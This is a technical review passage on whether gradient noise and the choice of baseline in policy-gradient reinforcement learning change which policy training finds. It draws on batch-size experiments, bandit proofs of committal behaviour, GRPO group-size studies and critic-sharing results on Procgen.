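After escaping a saddle, a policy climbs toward some peak, and the conjecture about flat policies concerns which peak that is. *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (Bedi, Parayil and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a theory of this choice for policy gradients. It compares policies that sample actions from a Gaussian distribution with policies that use heavier-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy, which produce extreme actions more often and occasionally very large gradients.

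In this analysis, the time it takes to leave a peak under Gaussian noise grows exponentially as the noise weakens. For example, if the noise multiplies the time by $e^5$, or about 150, halving its variance raises that factor to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Under heavy-tailed noise, a single jump can clear the peak, so the time depends on the peak's width and grows much more slowly as the noise weakens. Training therefore leaves narrow peaks sooner and spends more of its time on wide ones.

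The exponential dependence on noise size is relevant here because a baseline can change that size. If rewards and baselines are bounded, a baseline can't make the noise's tails heavier than the score's, because they only multiply the score by a bounded number. The exponential formula assumes that the noise has constant strength, but policy-gradient noise often fades as the policy settles.

A more basic problem is that two of the theory's assumptions, as stated, contradict each other. The theory models the gradient error as a process with heavy-tailed jumps. Its theorems assume both that rewards are bounded and that the expected return grows without limit as the parameters do, but bounded, discounted rewards give a bounded return.

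The experiments give stronger evidence about exploration than about the width of peaks. In one, a car starts near a goal with a reward of 10, and a goal with a reward of 500 lies farther away on the other side. The Cauchy policy learned to reach the larger reward and the Gaussian policy learned to reach the smaller one. But the Cauchy policy also takes more extreme actions, so it can find the distant goal regardless of how gradient noise affects its parameters. Bedi and colleagues measured returns, visited states and the heaviness of the gradients' tails, none of which shows how wide the final peaks were.

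## Whether noise changes the result when the data are fresh

Most of the evidence that noise affects which solution a network learns comes from networks trained repeatedly on the same examples, but policy-gradient algorithms usually generate new responses for every update. If noise only matters when data are reused, the conjecture about baselines loses most of its support.

### One pass or many

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (*Beyond Implicit Bias*, 2023) tested whether noise changes the result, using three networks at several batch sizes. They trained each network on a stream of mostly new examples, and separately on a smaller set repeated many times.

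| Network | Fresh data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images | 50,000 of the images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier | ImageNet photographs, ten passes | 128,000 of the photographs |
| GPT-2-small, a language model | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of the text |

The ImageNet runs weren't really a single pass, but random cropping and flipping made each photograph look a little different every time.

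With repeated data, the results matched the older large-batch experiments. All the runs improved together at first, and then the large-batch runs levelled off at a higher test loss than the small-batch ones. With fresh data, the larger batch had the lower loss at any given number of steps in all three networks.

Comparing runs by number of steps favours large batches, since a run with batches of 512 sees 16 times as many examples per step as one with batches of 32. Vyas and colleagues chose this measure to separate the effect of noise from the amount of computation. When they plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of examples instead, larger batches did worse with both fresh and repeated data. So the advantage of small batches with fresh data is that they learn faster per example.

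Explicit regularization can help even when the data are fresh and the network has little opportunity to memorize examples. On CIFAR-5m, a small amount of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, lowered the test loss in a single pass, though it may have done so by making optimization easier. Fresh data alone may therefore not explain why gradient noise gave no comparable benefit.

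### Cutting the noise partway through

If noisy runs have a higher loss, they may be heading for a different and worse solution, which Vyas and colleagues call the "fork in the road". Or they may be following the same route as the quiet runs but lagging behind, which they call the "golden path". To tell these apart, they started runs with small batches and increased the batch size partway through. After the increase, a run that was only lagging should soon join the path of the quiet runs, while one heading for a worse solution should stay worse.

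Raising the batch size from 64 to 512 sequences after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through GPT-2-small's training, made the loss drop sharply. The loss then followed almost exactly the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted later in time. The noisier, small-batch run had evidently reached a point that the large-batch run had passed earlier. On CIFAR-5m the curves matched without any shift. Cutting the batch size raised the loss at once, and the run then followed the noisier curve.

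Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the team also compared their predictions. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If one network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2.

One ResNet-18 was trained with batches of 32 for 1,500 steps and then with batches of 512, while another was trained with batches of 512 throughout. At equal loss, the average distance between them was almost the same as between two networks trained at 512 from different random seeds. A network that stayed at 32 was farther from the one trained at 512. GPT-2-small gave the same result, as did another CIFAR-5m test in which all runs started from the same weights, so differences in initialization weren't hiding an effect of noise.

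This is strong evidence that noise had no large, lasting effect on the networks' ordinary predictions, but weaker evidence about their internal computation. The test inputs came from the same source as the training data, so this measure would show no difference between the maze network that heads for the exit and the one that heads for the green door. Vyas and colleagues claim the golden path only for losses and predictions, and say that a naive version for the weights is false.

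The GPT-2 runs were also short, at about 4,800 steps. Nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so language-model gradients stay noisy even at the best possible loss, as they do under label noise. Label noise produces a slow drift along the valley floor of the loss, which may take much longer than these runs to appear.

Vyas and colleagues also prove that, on a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise of constant strength, the average position of the parameters follows the noiseless path exactly. But a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so the theorem cannot settle the dispute over whether noise moves the parameters towards flatter regions.

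### Later support and two complications

Later work on language-model pretraining mostly agrees with Vyas and colleagues. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) increased the batch size in stages during training. This gave a final loss 0.0053 lower than a constant small batch did, in 43% fewer steps, with no sign of harm on downstream tasks. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) also found that changing the batch size during a single pass gave a lower validation loss than either a small or a large fixed batch. In image classification with many passes, the same method gave a lower training loss than small batches, but small batches could do better on test images.

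Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. The networks they studied multiply several weight matrices together and can only compute linear functions. With fresh data, noise changed how long a network took to learn each component of the task, but not the order in which it learned them. Under their simplifying assumptions, the final distribution for each component was the same as without noise, unless the labels themselves were noisy.

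Language models with the same pretraining loss can still perform differently on later tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on simplified datasets until they reached the lowest possible pretraining loss, and those at the flattest minima transferred best. They also prove that minibatch noise favours flatter minima in language models. Their experiments varied the length of training, the model size and the training algorithm, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from noise.

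*Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which noise changes the outcome even though every batch is new. A network with two ReLU units first learns a task that makes the units respond to the same inputs, then a task that rewards separating them. Only inputs that activate one unit but not the other can push them apart. Weight decay shrinks the angle between the units throughout the first task, which makes such inputs exponentially rarer.

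In one simulation, the first task lasted 400,000 steps with batches of 16. If the angle starts near one radian and shrinks at the predicted rate, it is about two billionths of a radian when that task ends. By the paper's estimate, all later batches together should contain about 0.0002 useful inputs. Four runs with sampled batches stayed at an error of about 0.6. Training with the exact gradient from the same starting point separated the units and brought the error below 0.4.

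Switching to the exact gradient lets the network get unstuck, so in that sense it can still follow the path it would take without noise. But a run that keeps its batch size ends with a different function. This case is extreme because it needs a long first task and small steps. It also depends on which inputs the batches happen to contain, which a baseline doesn't control. Still, changing the task partway through training is closer to reinforcement learning than training on one fixed dataset is, because the situations a policy encounters change as it learns.

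### What reinforcement learning repeats

In reinforcement learning, the data are often only partly fresh, because prompts or game levels repeat even when the responses are new. Some algorithms also store old experience and train on it many times.

Training can involve only a few passes over the same problems. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on 4,853 maths problems, generating eight responses each time it saw a problem. After 122,880 responses, it had seen each problem about three times on average and had used each response for only one update. In the experiments by Vyas and colleagues, training on repeated data looked like training on fresh data for a while before the two diverged, and ten passes over altered photographs still behaved like fresh data. Three passes over the prompts, with new responses each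 time, are probably closer to the fresh case, while an agent that plays the same few levels thousands of times is closer to the repeated case.

In those supervised experiments, every batch came from the same source whatever the network had learned, so noisy runs received the same corrective examples as quiet ones. A policy, by contrast, influences its own data. If it drifts away from a good strategy by chance, it will sample that strategy less often. A strategy with a probability of 10% appears in 57% of groups of eight responses, but one with a probability of 1% appears in only 8%.

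Removing the noise doesn't quickly undo this, because even the exact gradient is slow to revive a rare good action, as Mei and Osband showed. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses between a strategy with reward 1 and another with reward 0.9. If $p$ is the probability of the better one, the exact gradient is $0.1\,p(1-p)$. With a step size of 1, noiseless training takes roughly this long to make the better strategy 90% likely:

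| Probability of the better strategy when the noise stops | Steps to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.1 | 266 |
| 0.01 | 1,215 |

All three policies are converging to the same solution, so the golden path hypothesis holds in the long run. But a policy that needs nine times as many steps may not reach that solution before the training budget runs out. Nobody appears to have repeated the snapping test with a policy gradient. A policy might fail the test only because it rejoins the path too slowly.

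### Small batches with replayed experience

The clearest benefit of small batches in reinforcement learning appears in agents that reuse their data heavily. In *Small batch deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro (2023) studied value-based agents, which predict the return from each action and choose the highest. These agents train on random batches of past experience drawn from a replay memory. Cutting the batch size from 32 to 8 improved one such agent, QR-DQN, on 38 of 60 Atari games. The average gain was 98%. On a set of 20 games, a measure that ignores extreme scores rose by about 50%.

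No learning rate the team tried made the larger batch perform as well as the smaller one. The smaller batch's advantage also depended on multi-step returns, which add up several actual rewards before relying on the network's own prediction. DQN, a basic agent that doesn't use multi-step returns, didn't benefit from the smaller batch until the team added them.

Cutting the batch size from 32 to 8 adds noise, but if the number of updates per game frame stays the same, the agent also reuses each stored experience a quarter as often. In one control, the team split each batch of 32 into four updates on 8 experiences each. This made single updates noisier without reducing reuse, but it produced no consistent gain. The result suggests that noisy updates aren't enough by themselves, although the control also quadrupled the number of updates.

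Small batches also tended to help on four games that are hard to explore, once the agents had stopped taking deliberately random actions. Noise in the parameters may have replaced that randomness, in which case it changed the data the agents collected. Obando-Ceron and colleagues report scores and statistics of the networks during training, but not whether the agents played differently. These agents also don't use policy gradients, so the results are at most weak evidence about baselines.

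### Why retuned batch sizes hardly test noise

The maths experiments by Li and colleagues, published in August 2026, are much closer to current practice. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO and varied the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096, multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt2$ each time they doubled the batch. The accuracy curves for 64 to 1,024 prompts nearly coincided when plotted against the number of responses used. Runs with the two largest batches learned more slowly, needing about 197,000 responses instead of 123,000 to reach 77% on competition problems.

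A short calculation shows that the learning-rate rule holds the effect of the noise roughly constant, so the results don't establish that noise makes no difference across a sixteenfold range. The optimizer, Adam, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. When noise dominates, that size is about $\sigma/\sqrt B$, where $B$ is the number of responses per update and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of one response. Each step then has length about $\eta$, the learning rate, and a mostly random direction. Its systematic part is $\eta\sqrt B\,\lVert g\rVert/\sigma$, where $g$ is the true gradient.

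Using $N$ responses takes $N/B$ steps. Systematic movement adds up directly and the variances of independent random steps add, which gives

$$\text{systematic movement} \approx \frac{N\eta\lVert g\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt B}, \qquad \text{variance of random movement} \approx \frac{N\eta^2}{B}.$$

If $\eta = \kappa\sqrt B$ for some constant $\kappa$, these become $N\kappa\lVert g\rVert/\sigma$ and $N\kappa^2$, neither of which depends on the batch size. Runs that follow the rule therefore wander equally far after the same number of responses, so their agreement can't show whether the wandering matters.

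The same thing happens in other kinds of training. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the ratio of gradient noise to the squared true gradient in supervised image classification, language modelling and image generation. Runs with batch sizes up to 16 times apart followed nearly the same course when each had a well-chosen learning rate. The match can't be exact in every direction, though. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) shows in a simple model that the right rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size shifts from square-root to linear in directions where curvature is high relative to noise.

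One run in the study of maths problems broke the rule by using 256 prompts with the learning rate meant for 128. It needed 67% more responses than the reference run to reach the target. By the formula above, its random movement had half the variance per response, so it had accumulated about 83% as much variance as the reference run when it reached the target. Even this run therefore barely changed the total noise. The study measured only validation accuracy, and Li and colleagues note that runs with equal accuracy may have learned different policies.

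Because $\sigma$ appears only in the systematic part of the formula, a better baseline has a different effect under Adam than under plain gradient steps. Under plain gradient steps, a baseline that halves $\sigma$ cuts the variance of the random movement to a quarter. Under Adam with a fixed learning rate, it leaves the random movement per response unchanged and doubles the systematic movement, so the policy reaches the same point with half as many responses and half the accumulated variance. A better baseline would still reduce random movement relative to learning, but by less than the drop in gradient variance suggests. This assumes that noise dominates and ignores any change in the shape of the noise distribution.

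### Runs that collapse

The curves coincide less closely when training takes several steps on each batch of responses. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) used eight steps per batch with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same square-root rule. At the highest learning rate, doubling the batch size increased the number of responses needed by about 36%. They attribute this to curvature, because training with larger batches takes fewer, longer steps and so overshoots more.

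They also removed the usual clip on probability ratios, and runs collapsed. A run with 4,096 responses per batch collapsed after 56 to 80 steps and one with 512 after 648, but both had used 30,000 to 50,000 responses. Either systematic or random movement could explain this agreement, since the square-root rule preserves both. Halving the learning rate distinguishes them, because it should double the time to collapse if systematic movement is responsible and quadruple it if random movement is. The measurements favoured systematic movement, so even this drastic change in the final policy doesn't seem to have come mainly from noise.

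Chance still mattered in individual runs. With the clip in place, two small-batch runs that differed only in random seed finished at 22.9% and 4.8% accuracy, the second after collapsing late in training. A researcher who ran each baseline only once could easily mistake a difference like that for an effect of the baseline. *Two Clocks* reports accuracy, collapse and training statistics, but not whether the models that didn't collapse solved problems differently.

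### Group size at a fixed budget

Researchers can also vary noise by changing how they divide a fixed number of responses among prompts. For $m$ prompts with $G$ responses each, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, bound the total gradient noise by an expression of the form

$$\frac1m\left(c_1 + \frac{c_2}{G} + \frac{c_3}{G^2}\right).$$

The first term comes from the prompts, the second from the sampled responses, and the third from error in the group mean. If the budget $B = mG$ is fixed, the expression becomes $(c_1G + c_2 + c_3/G)/B$, which is smallest at $G = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. Larger groups give a more accurate baseline but leave fewer prompts in the budget.

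Suppose the best group size is 32. Groups of 8 and 128 then have the same total noise by this formula. Leaving aside the constant $c_2$, about 94% of that noise comes from error in the baseline with groups of 8, and from the choice of prompts with groups of 128. Comparing these two settings would be a good way to test whether the source of the noise affects which policy training finds.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with 1,024 responses per step and groups of 4 to 128. They ran each setting five times. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant. On the harder MATH problems, single runs of a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 74.9% and 78.2% with 1,024 responses per step, and between 76.7% and 77.6% with 4,096.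 The spread was narrower with more responses, as one would expect if noise had caused it, but single runs can't establish that it did.

Group size also changes how often prompts repeat. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so 800 steps with groups of 4 go through them about 27 times. With groups of 128, training doesn't finish a single pass. The comparison therefore changes both noise and repetition, which makes it hard to tell whether noise matters only when data repeat. The experiments measured test accuracy, so they can't show whether group size affected how the models reached their answers.

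### Comparing baselines and behaviour

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned critic with the group mean as baselines, across batch sizes in more than 1,200 runs. The critic generally scored higher with small batches. With larger ones, the group mean usually caught up or overtook it, though on some longer tasks with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the critic stayed ahead even at the largest batch. The group mean thus generally compared worse with small batches, where its extra noise is largest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if that noise led to better policies.

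The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because their algorithm also replaced part of the actual return with the critic's predictions, which biases the gradient. To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues approximate an update's alignment with the true gradient by $c/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where 1 means perfect alignment. The constant $c$ is the alignment of the average update, and $\nu$ is the noise relative to the average update's squared length.

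Suppose the critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and the group mean gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 10 responses per batch, the critic's updates are better aligned, at 0.24 against 0.10. With 10,000, the group mean's updates are better aligned, at 0.95 against 0.80. Bias and noise can therefore produce the crossover even if noise doesn't affect which policy training tends to produce, and the study compared only scores.

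*AsyncWebRL* (2026) also compared behaviour. It trained web-browsing agents with batches of 32 and 128 at the same learning rate, so the noise differed between the runs. The run with the smaller batch improved faster at first and varied more from update to update, but both runs were at a test reward of about 0.40 after ten hours and ended roughly level. Both agents' actions became less varied, and both agents took fewer steps per task while writing more tokens at each step. With only two runs and such broad averages, this is evidence against a large change in the agents' style, but the agents could still rely on different cues when choosing what to click.

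## Effects of baselines that the amount of noise does not explain

When two baselines give equal variance but lead to different policies, the noise must differ in some other way, such as whether a typical update improves the policy or makes it worse. A learned baseline that shares a network with the policy can also affect the policy independently of the noise. A test of the conjecture about flat policies has to rule out both effects.

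### Equal variance, different policies

Chung and colleagues held the variance constant by comparing baselines at equal distances above and below the minimum-variance one. Their bandit had three arms that paid 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose the worst arm 88% of the time and the best arm less than 1% of the time. They trained this policy with the natural policy gradient, 15 times with each baseline.

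Some runs with a baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance one settled on the arm that pays 0.7, but every run found the best arm when the baseline was 0.5 above it. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to find the best arm, while runs with the value baseline were slow but always found it. A repeat with 40 runs per baseline gave the same pattern. But when all three arms were equally likely at first, only the low baseline still led to failed runs.

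Baselines that give the same variance can still change the policy differently, as in a bandit with two arms that give rewards of 1 and 0. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing the better arm. Ignoring the step size, the natural gradient changes the policy's single parameter by $(1-b)/p$ after the better arm and by $b/(1-p)$ after the worse one, where $b$ is the baseline. A positive change makes the better arm more likely. At $p = 0.1$ the minimum-variance baseline is 0.9, and the table compares it with baselines 2 lower and 2 higher.

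| Baseline | After the better arm (10% of samples) | After the worse arm (90%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 21 | −1.2 | 1 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.9 | −19 | 3.2 | 1 | 44 |

With one parameter, the noise can't differ in direction either, but the noise under the low baseline is the mirror image of the noise under the high one. With the low baseline, nine updates in ten make the policy worse, and the tenth improves it by more than the other nine worsen it. But each harmful update makes the sample that produces the helpful one rarer. With the high baseline, the typical update improves the policy and a rare one makes it worse.

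The variances are equal only when the two baselines are compared at the same policy. Once two runs have reached different policies, their noise can differ in size, so equal variance at each policy doesn't mean that the noise is equally large over two whole runs.

### How a low baseline traps a policy

If the baseline is below every reward, the reward minus the baseline is always positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took, even a bad one. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the baseline is above most rewards, the policy usually becomes less likely to repeat the action it just took and keeps trying others, which they call non-committal behaviour.

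Committal behaviour is much more dangerous under the natural gradient, because its updates don't shrink as the policy becomes more certain. For example, the two-armed policy might start at $p = 0.5$, with a baseline of −1 and a step size of 0.5, and happen to keep choosing the worse arm.

| Consecutive choices of the worse arm | Probability of the better arm, natural gradient | Probability of the better arm, ordinary gradient |
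|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.17 |
| 100 | about $10^{-22}$ | about 0.02 |

Under the natural gradient, the chance of choosing the worse arm every time is the product of that arm's probabilities at each step. This product converges to about 0.24, so nearly a quarter of runs never sample the better arm. Under the ordinary gradient, the product goes to zero, so every run eventually samples the better arm.

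Chung and colleagues proved that with any fixed negative baseline in this bandit, the natural gradient has a positive chance of choosing the worse arm forever. They also ran this method 100 times at each of three step sizes with a baseline of −1. After 200 steps, 5% of runs had converged to the worse arm at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

They then worked out how far the baseline can be from the minimum-variance one before the trap appears. If $b = b^* + \varepsilon$, choosing the worse arm changes the parameter by $1 + \varepsilon/(1-p)$. As the probability of choosing the worse arm approaches one, $p$ goes to zero and the change approaches $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is less than −1, this is negative and the policy can get stuck. If $\varepsilon$ is between −1 and 1, the change is positive in that region, and the policy converges to the better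 arm in probability. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the policy gets arbitrarily close to always choosing the better arm at some point, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it stays there. Baselines with $\varepsilon = -2$ and $\varepsilon = 2$ give the same gradient variance at every policy, but only the first can trap the policy permanently.

### When the least noisy baseline is worse

In the two-armed bandit, removing all the noise also removes the risk that the policy settles on the worse arm, but with three arms, minimizing variance can cause this kind of failure. Chung and colleagues proved this for a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from equal probabilities. The minimum-variance baseline is then about 0.57, so choosing the second arm reinforces it. As that arm becomes more probable, its weight in the minimum-variance formula falls, and the baseline moves towards 0.5, the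 average of the other two rewards. The second arm's reward stays above the baseline, so choosing it keeps reinforcing it, and with positive probability the policy chooses it forever.

Any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this. It reinforces the best arm and discourages the other two, so each update moves the policy towards the best arm, whichever arm is sampled. Chung and colleagues call this a gap baseline and prove that the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1 despite the higher variance. It isn't practical, because choosing one requires knowing the approximate rewards of the two best arms.

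The next table shows a policy that has nearly settled on the second arm and divides the remaining probability equally between the other two. The push is the change in the second arm's parameter each time the policy chooses that arm. Neither the push nor the variance includes the step size.

| Baseline | Variance at 98% | Variance at 99.8% | Push at 98% | Push at 99.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-variance | 50 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
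| Value | 57 | 579 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Gap, 0.85 | 74 | 744 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| None | 99 | 999 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The minimum-variance and value baselines differ little in variance, but the push under the minimum-variance baseline is fifty times as large as under the value baseline, and then five hundred times as large.

### Convergence with unbounded variance

All four variances in the table increase about tenfold as the policy becomes more certain, and they have no upper limit. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) proved that the natural gradient still converges to the best policy with a value baseline, but can fail to do so without one if all rewards are positive. They argue that lower variance can't be what prevents the failure, because the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline.

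Their explanation depends on how fast the probability of a policy's other actions falls. If their total probability at step $t$ is $1/t^2$, starting from step 2, the chance that the policy never samples any of them again is one half. If the total is $1/t$, this chance is zero. The boundary between safe and unsafe updates therefore lies at $1/t$.

Without a baseline, the parameter of an arm that the policy keeps choosing increases by a roughly constant amount each time. It therefore grows in proportion to $t$, and the probability of the other arms falls exponentially. With the value baseline, the increases shrink as the arm's probability approaches 1, because the baseline is the expected reward, which approaches that arm's reward. The parameter then grows only like $\log t$, and the other probabilities fall no faster than $1/t$, so the policy keeps sampling the other arms. Once the better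 arms become likely enough relative to the worse ones, the expected reward rises above the dominant arm's reward, and that arm starts to lose probability.

The contrast with variance is weaker for bandits with random rewards, because the proof makes the step size proportional to the chosen arm's probability. The natural gradient divides by the same probability, so the two cancel and the actual steps stay bounded. The theorem for problems with several states avoids this weakness by using a constant step size, but it assumes that the algorithm knows the exact value of every state and action, and that training can start from any state. Mei, Chung and colleagues leave open what happens when the baseline is only an estimate.

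Convergence may also be too slow to help. In one simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had a mean reward of 0.97 and the second best 0.95, with large random errors in the rewards. The policy initially chose the second-best arm with probability 0.88 and took about eight million iterations to move away from it, far longer than most training runs last.

### Which results need the natural gradient

The proofs of permanent failure apply to the natural gradient in bandits. The convergence theorems described earlier rule out such failures under the ordinary gradient when there is one best arm, but the baseline can still affect where a run of limited length ends. Chung and colleagues trained the three-armed policy with the ordinary gradient, starting from equal probabilities. Some runs with the low baseline hadn't reached the best arm by the end of training, while all runs with the other baselines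 had reached it.

The experiments also included small grid worlds, in which an agent walks to one of several goals. The larger one had four rooms and goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best goal in the farthest room. Under the natural gradient, a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance one left agents with policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines kept the policy more varied and earned higher returns, though the policy didn't fully converge.

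Under the ordinary gradient, the results in the same rooms were less clear. Baselines at equal distances above and below the minimum-variance one gave similar returns. When the team scaled those distances to match the typical size of an advantage, the higher baselines again kept the policy more varied, but this time they lowered the return. In a smaller grid with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far one worth 1, though, higher baselines made the ordinary gradient more likely to find the better goal. Chung and colleagues say they don't fully understand the difference between the two gradients.

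In the bandits, the cause is that the policy learns from data that its own choices produce. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient finds the best arm with any bounded baseline if a separate policy chooses the actions and tries every arm often enough, and the algorithm reweights the samples to correct for this. In these problems, collecting data this way lets the learner find the best arm even when the reweighting increases the variance.

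### The sign of the update in language models

Language-model training mostly uses clipped and rescaled versions of the ordinary gradient, so the bandit theorems don't apply directly, but the sign of the advantage seems to matter in this setting too. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared models trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages with models trained only on tokens with non-positive ones. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, collapsed most severely in the first group and stayed high in the second. This fits the account of committal behaviour, but discarding half the tokens also changes the average update, so noise isn't the only difference.

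*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantile of a group's rewards as the baseline instead of their mean. When answers score 0 or 1, this baseline is 0 if the group's success rate is at or below a threshold and 1 if it is above, so only right answers produce updates on hard problems and only wrong answers do on easy ones. About 80% of responses had an advantage of exactly zero. Entropy was steadier than with the group mean, and first-attempt accuracy rose on three sets of competition problems.

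They also give a proof that a higher baseline raises entropy on average, but the proof leaves out the average advantage. For a softmax policy, the exact gradient multiplies each action's probability by its advantage minus the average advantage. The baseline cancels in this subtraction, so to first order it has no effect on the expected entropy. The effect in the experiments must therefore come from sampling noise or from some departure from the unbiased gradient.

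One such departure is the quantile, which depends on the rewards of the same responses that it adjusts. With groups of two, a threshold of one half and no division by the standard deviation, only groups with one right and one wrong answer produce an update, and only the right answer contributes to it. If the model succeeds with probability $q$, the average update is $1-q$ times what it would be with an independent baseline. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time therefore has a tenth of the influence it would have with an independent baseline. The bias is smaller in large groups whose success rate is far from the threshold, but the method still changes the average update as well as the noise.

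Clipping the importance weights is another departure. Suppose the software that generates responses chooses A and B equally often, while the current policy would choose A 80% of the time. The correct weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and clipping them to between 0.8 and 1.2 changes them to 1.2 and 0.8. If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, the average update with a single logistic parameter is:

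| Baseline | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

With clipping, the average update is more than twice as large with a baseline of 1 as with a baseline of 0. Han and Hu describe a remedy called score centering, which subtracts the average weighted score from each weighted score before multiplying by the reward. In this example, the average update is then 0.22 for every baseline, which still differs from the true gradient of 0.16. Han and Hu show that the group mean alone doesn't generally remove the bias when the algorithm clips each token's ratio separately, so a comparison of baselines would need score centering as well.

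A learned baseline can also alter the size of the policy's steps. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studied tasks in which the reward drops abruptly to zero beyond a threshold. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a baseline made plain REINFORCE much steadier near the threshold, but at 0.0001 it didn't prevent failed runs. The baseline made much less difference with adaptive step sizes. In those runs, the gradients from training the baseline were normalized together with the policy's gradients, so the baseline affected the scale of the policy's updates as well as the rewards they used.

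### Baselines that share a network with the policy

When the policy and the critic share a network, training the critic to predict value also changes the features that the policy uses. This would happen even if the policy gradient had no noise.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the problem with two levels of a game called Ninja. Both levels begin in effectively the same situation, and the correct move in both is to go right, but an agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the two starting positions have values of about 9.76 and 9.51. The agent can't see how long the level is, so to predict these values accurately, the critic has to recognize the level from details such as the colour of the background. If the policy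 uses the same features, its actions may depend on those details too, and the agent may do badly in a level with a new background.

Policy gradients are often too sparse and noisy to teach a separate policy network good visual features, so Raileanu and Fergus also trained the network to predict advantages. An advantage compares actions within a state and depends less on how much of the level remains than the state's value does. They tested this method, DAAC, on Procgen, 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game, and then played levels drawn from the full range.

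*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) used the same games and amount of training but found a different ranking. The scores below are percentages of the test score of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard policy-gradient algorithm), averaged over all the games.

| Algorithm | How the policy's features learn | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
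|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Shared with the critic | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Separate network, periodically trained to predict value | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | Separate network, trained to predict advantages | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| DCPG | Shared with a critic that learns less often, from more data | not tested | 184.5 |

In the first study, DAAC scored lower than PPG on the training levels (131.0 against 144.5) but higher on the test levels, as one would expect if predicting value encourages memorization. But Raileanu and Fergus had chosen DAAC's settings separately for each game. When Moon and colleagues used the same settings for all the games, DAAC did worse than PPG.

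DCPG, the algorithm Moon and colleagues propose, shares a network between the policy and the critic and still generalized best, so sharing isn't harmful in itself. They attribute poor generalization to critics that memorize. They measured whether an update that improves the value prediction for one state also improves predictions for others, and found that this benefit shrank as the number of training levels grew. DCPG reduced this sign of memorization by holding the value predictions nearly fixed while the policy trains, then updating them on a larger collection of experience.

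Both teams ran tests that help separate the effect of the features from that of the baseline. Raileanu and Fergus kept DAAC's separate critic for computing advantages, but trained the policy network to predict value instead of advantage. This version did worse than DAAC on both training and test levels in four games. Moon and colleagues added a second critic to DCPG, trained it as intensively as PPG's critic, and used it only to compute advantages, so the original critic only shaped the features. This version still did better than PPG on test levels in the four games they examined. In both cases, changing how the network learned features made a difference while the method of training the baseline stayed much the same, which is fairly good evidence for an effect that doesn't depend on gradient noise.

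Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with less accurate value predictions did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence because training on more levels both makes values harder to predict and helps the policy generalize, so the correlation would probably appear even if accurate value predictions did no harm.

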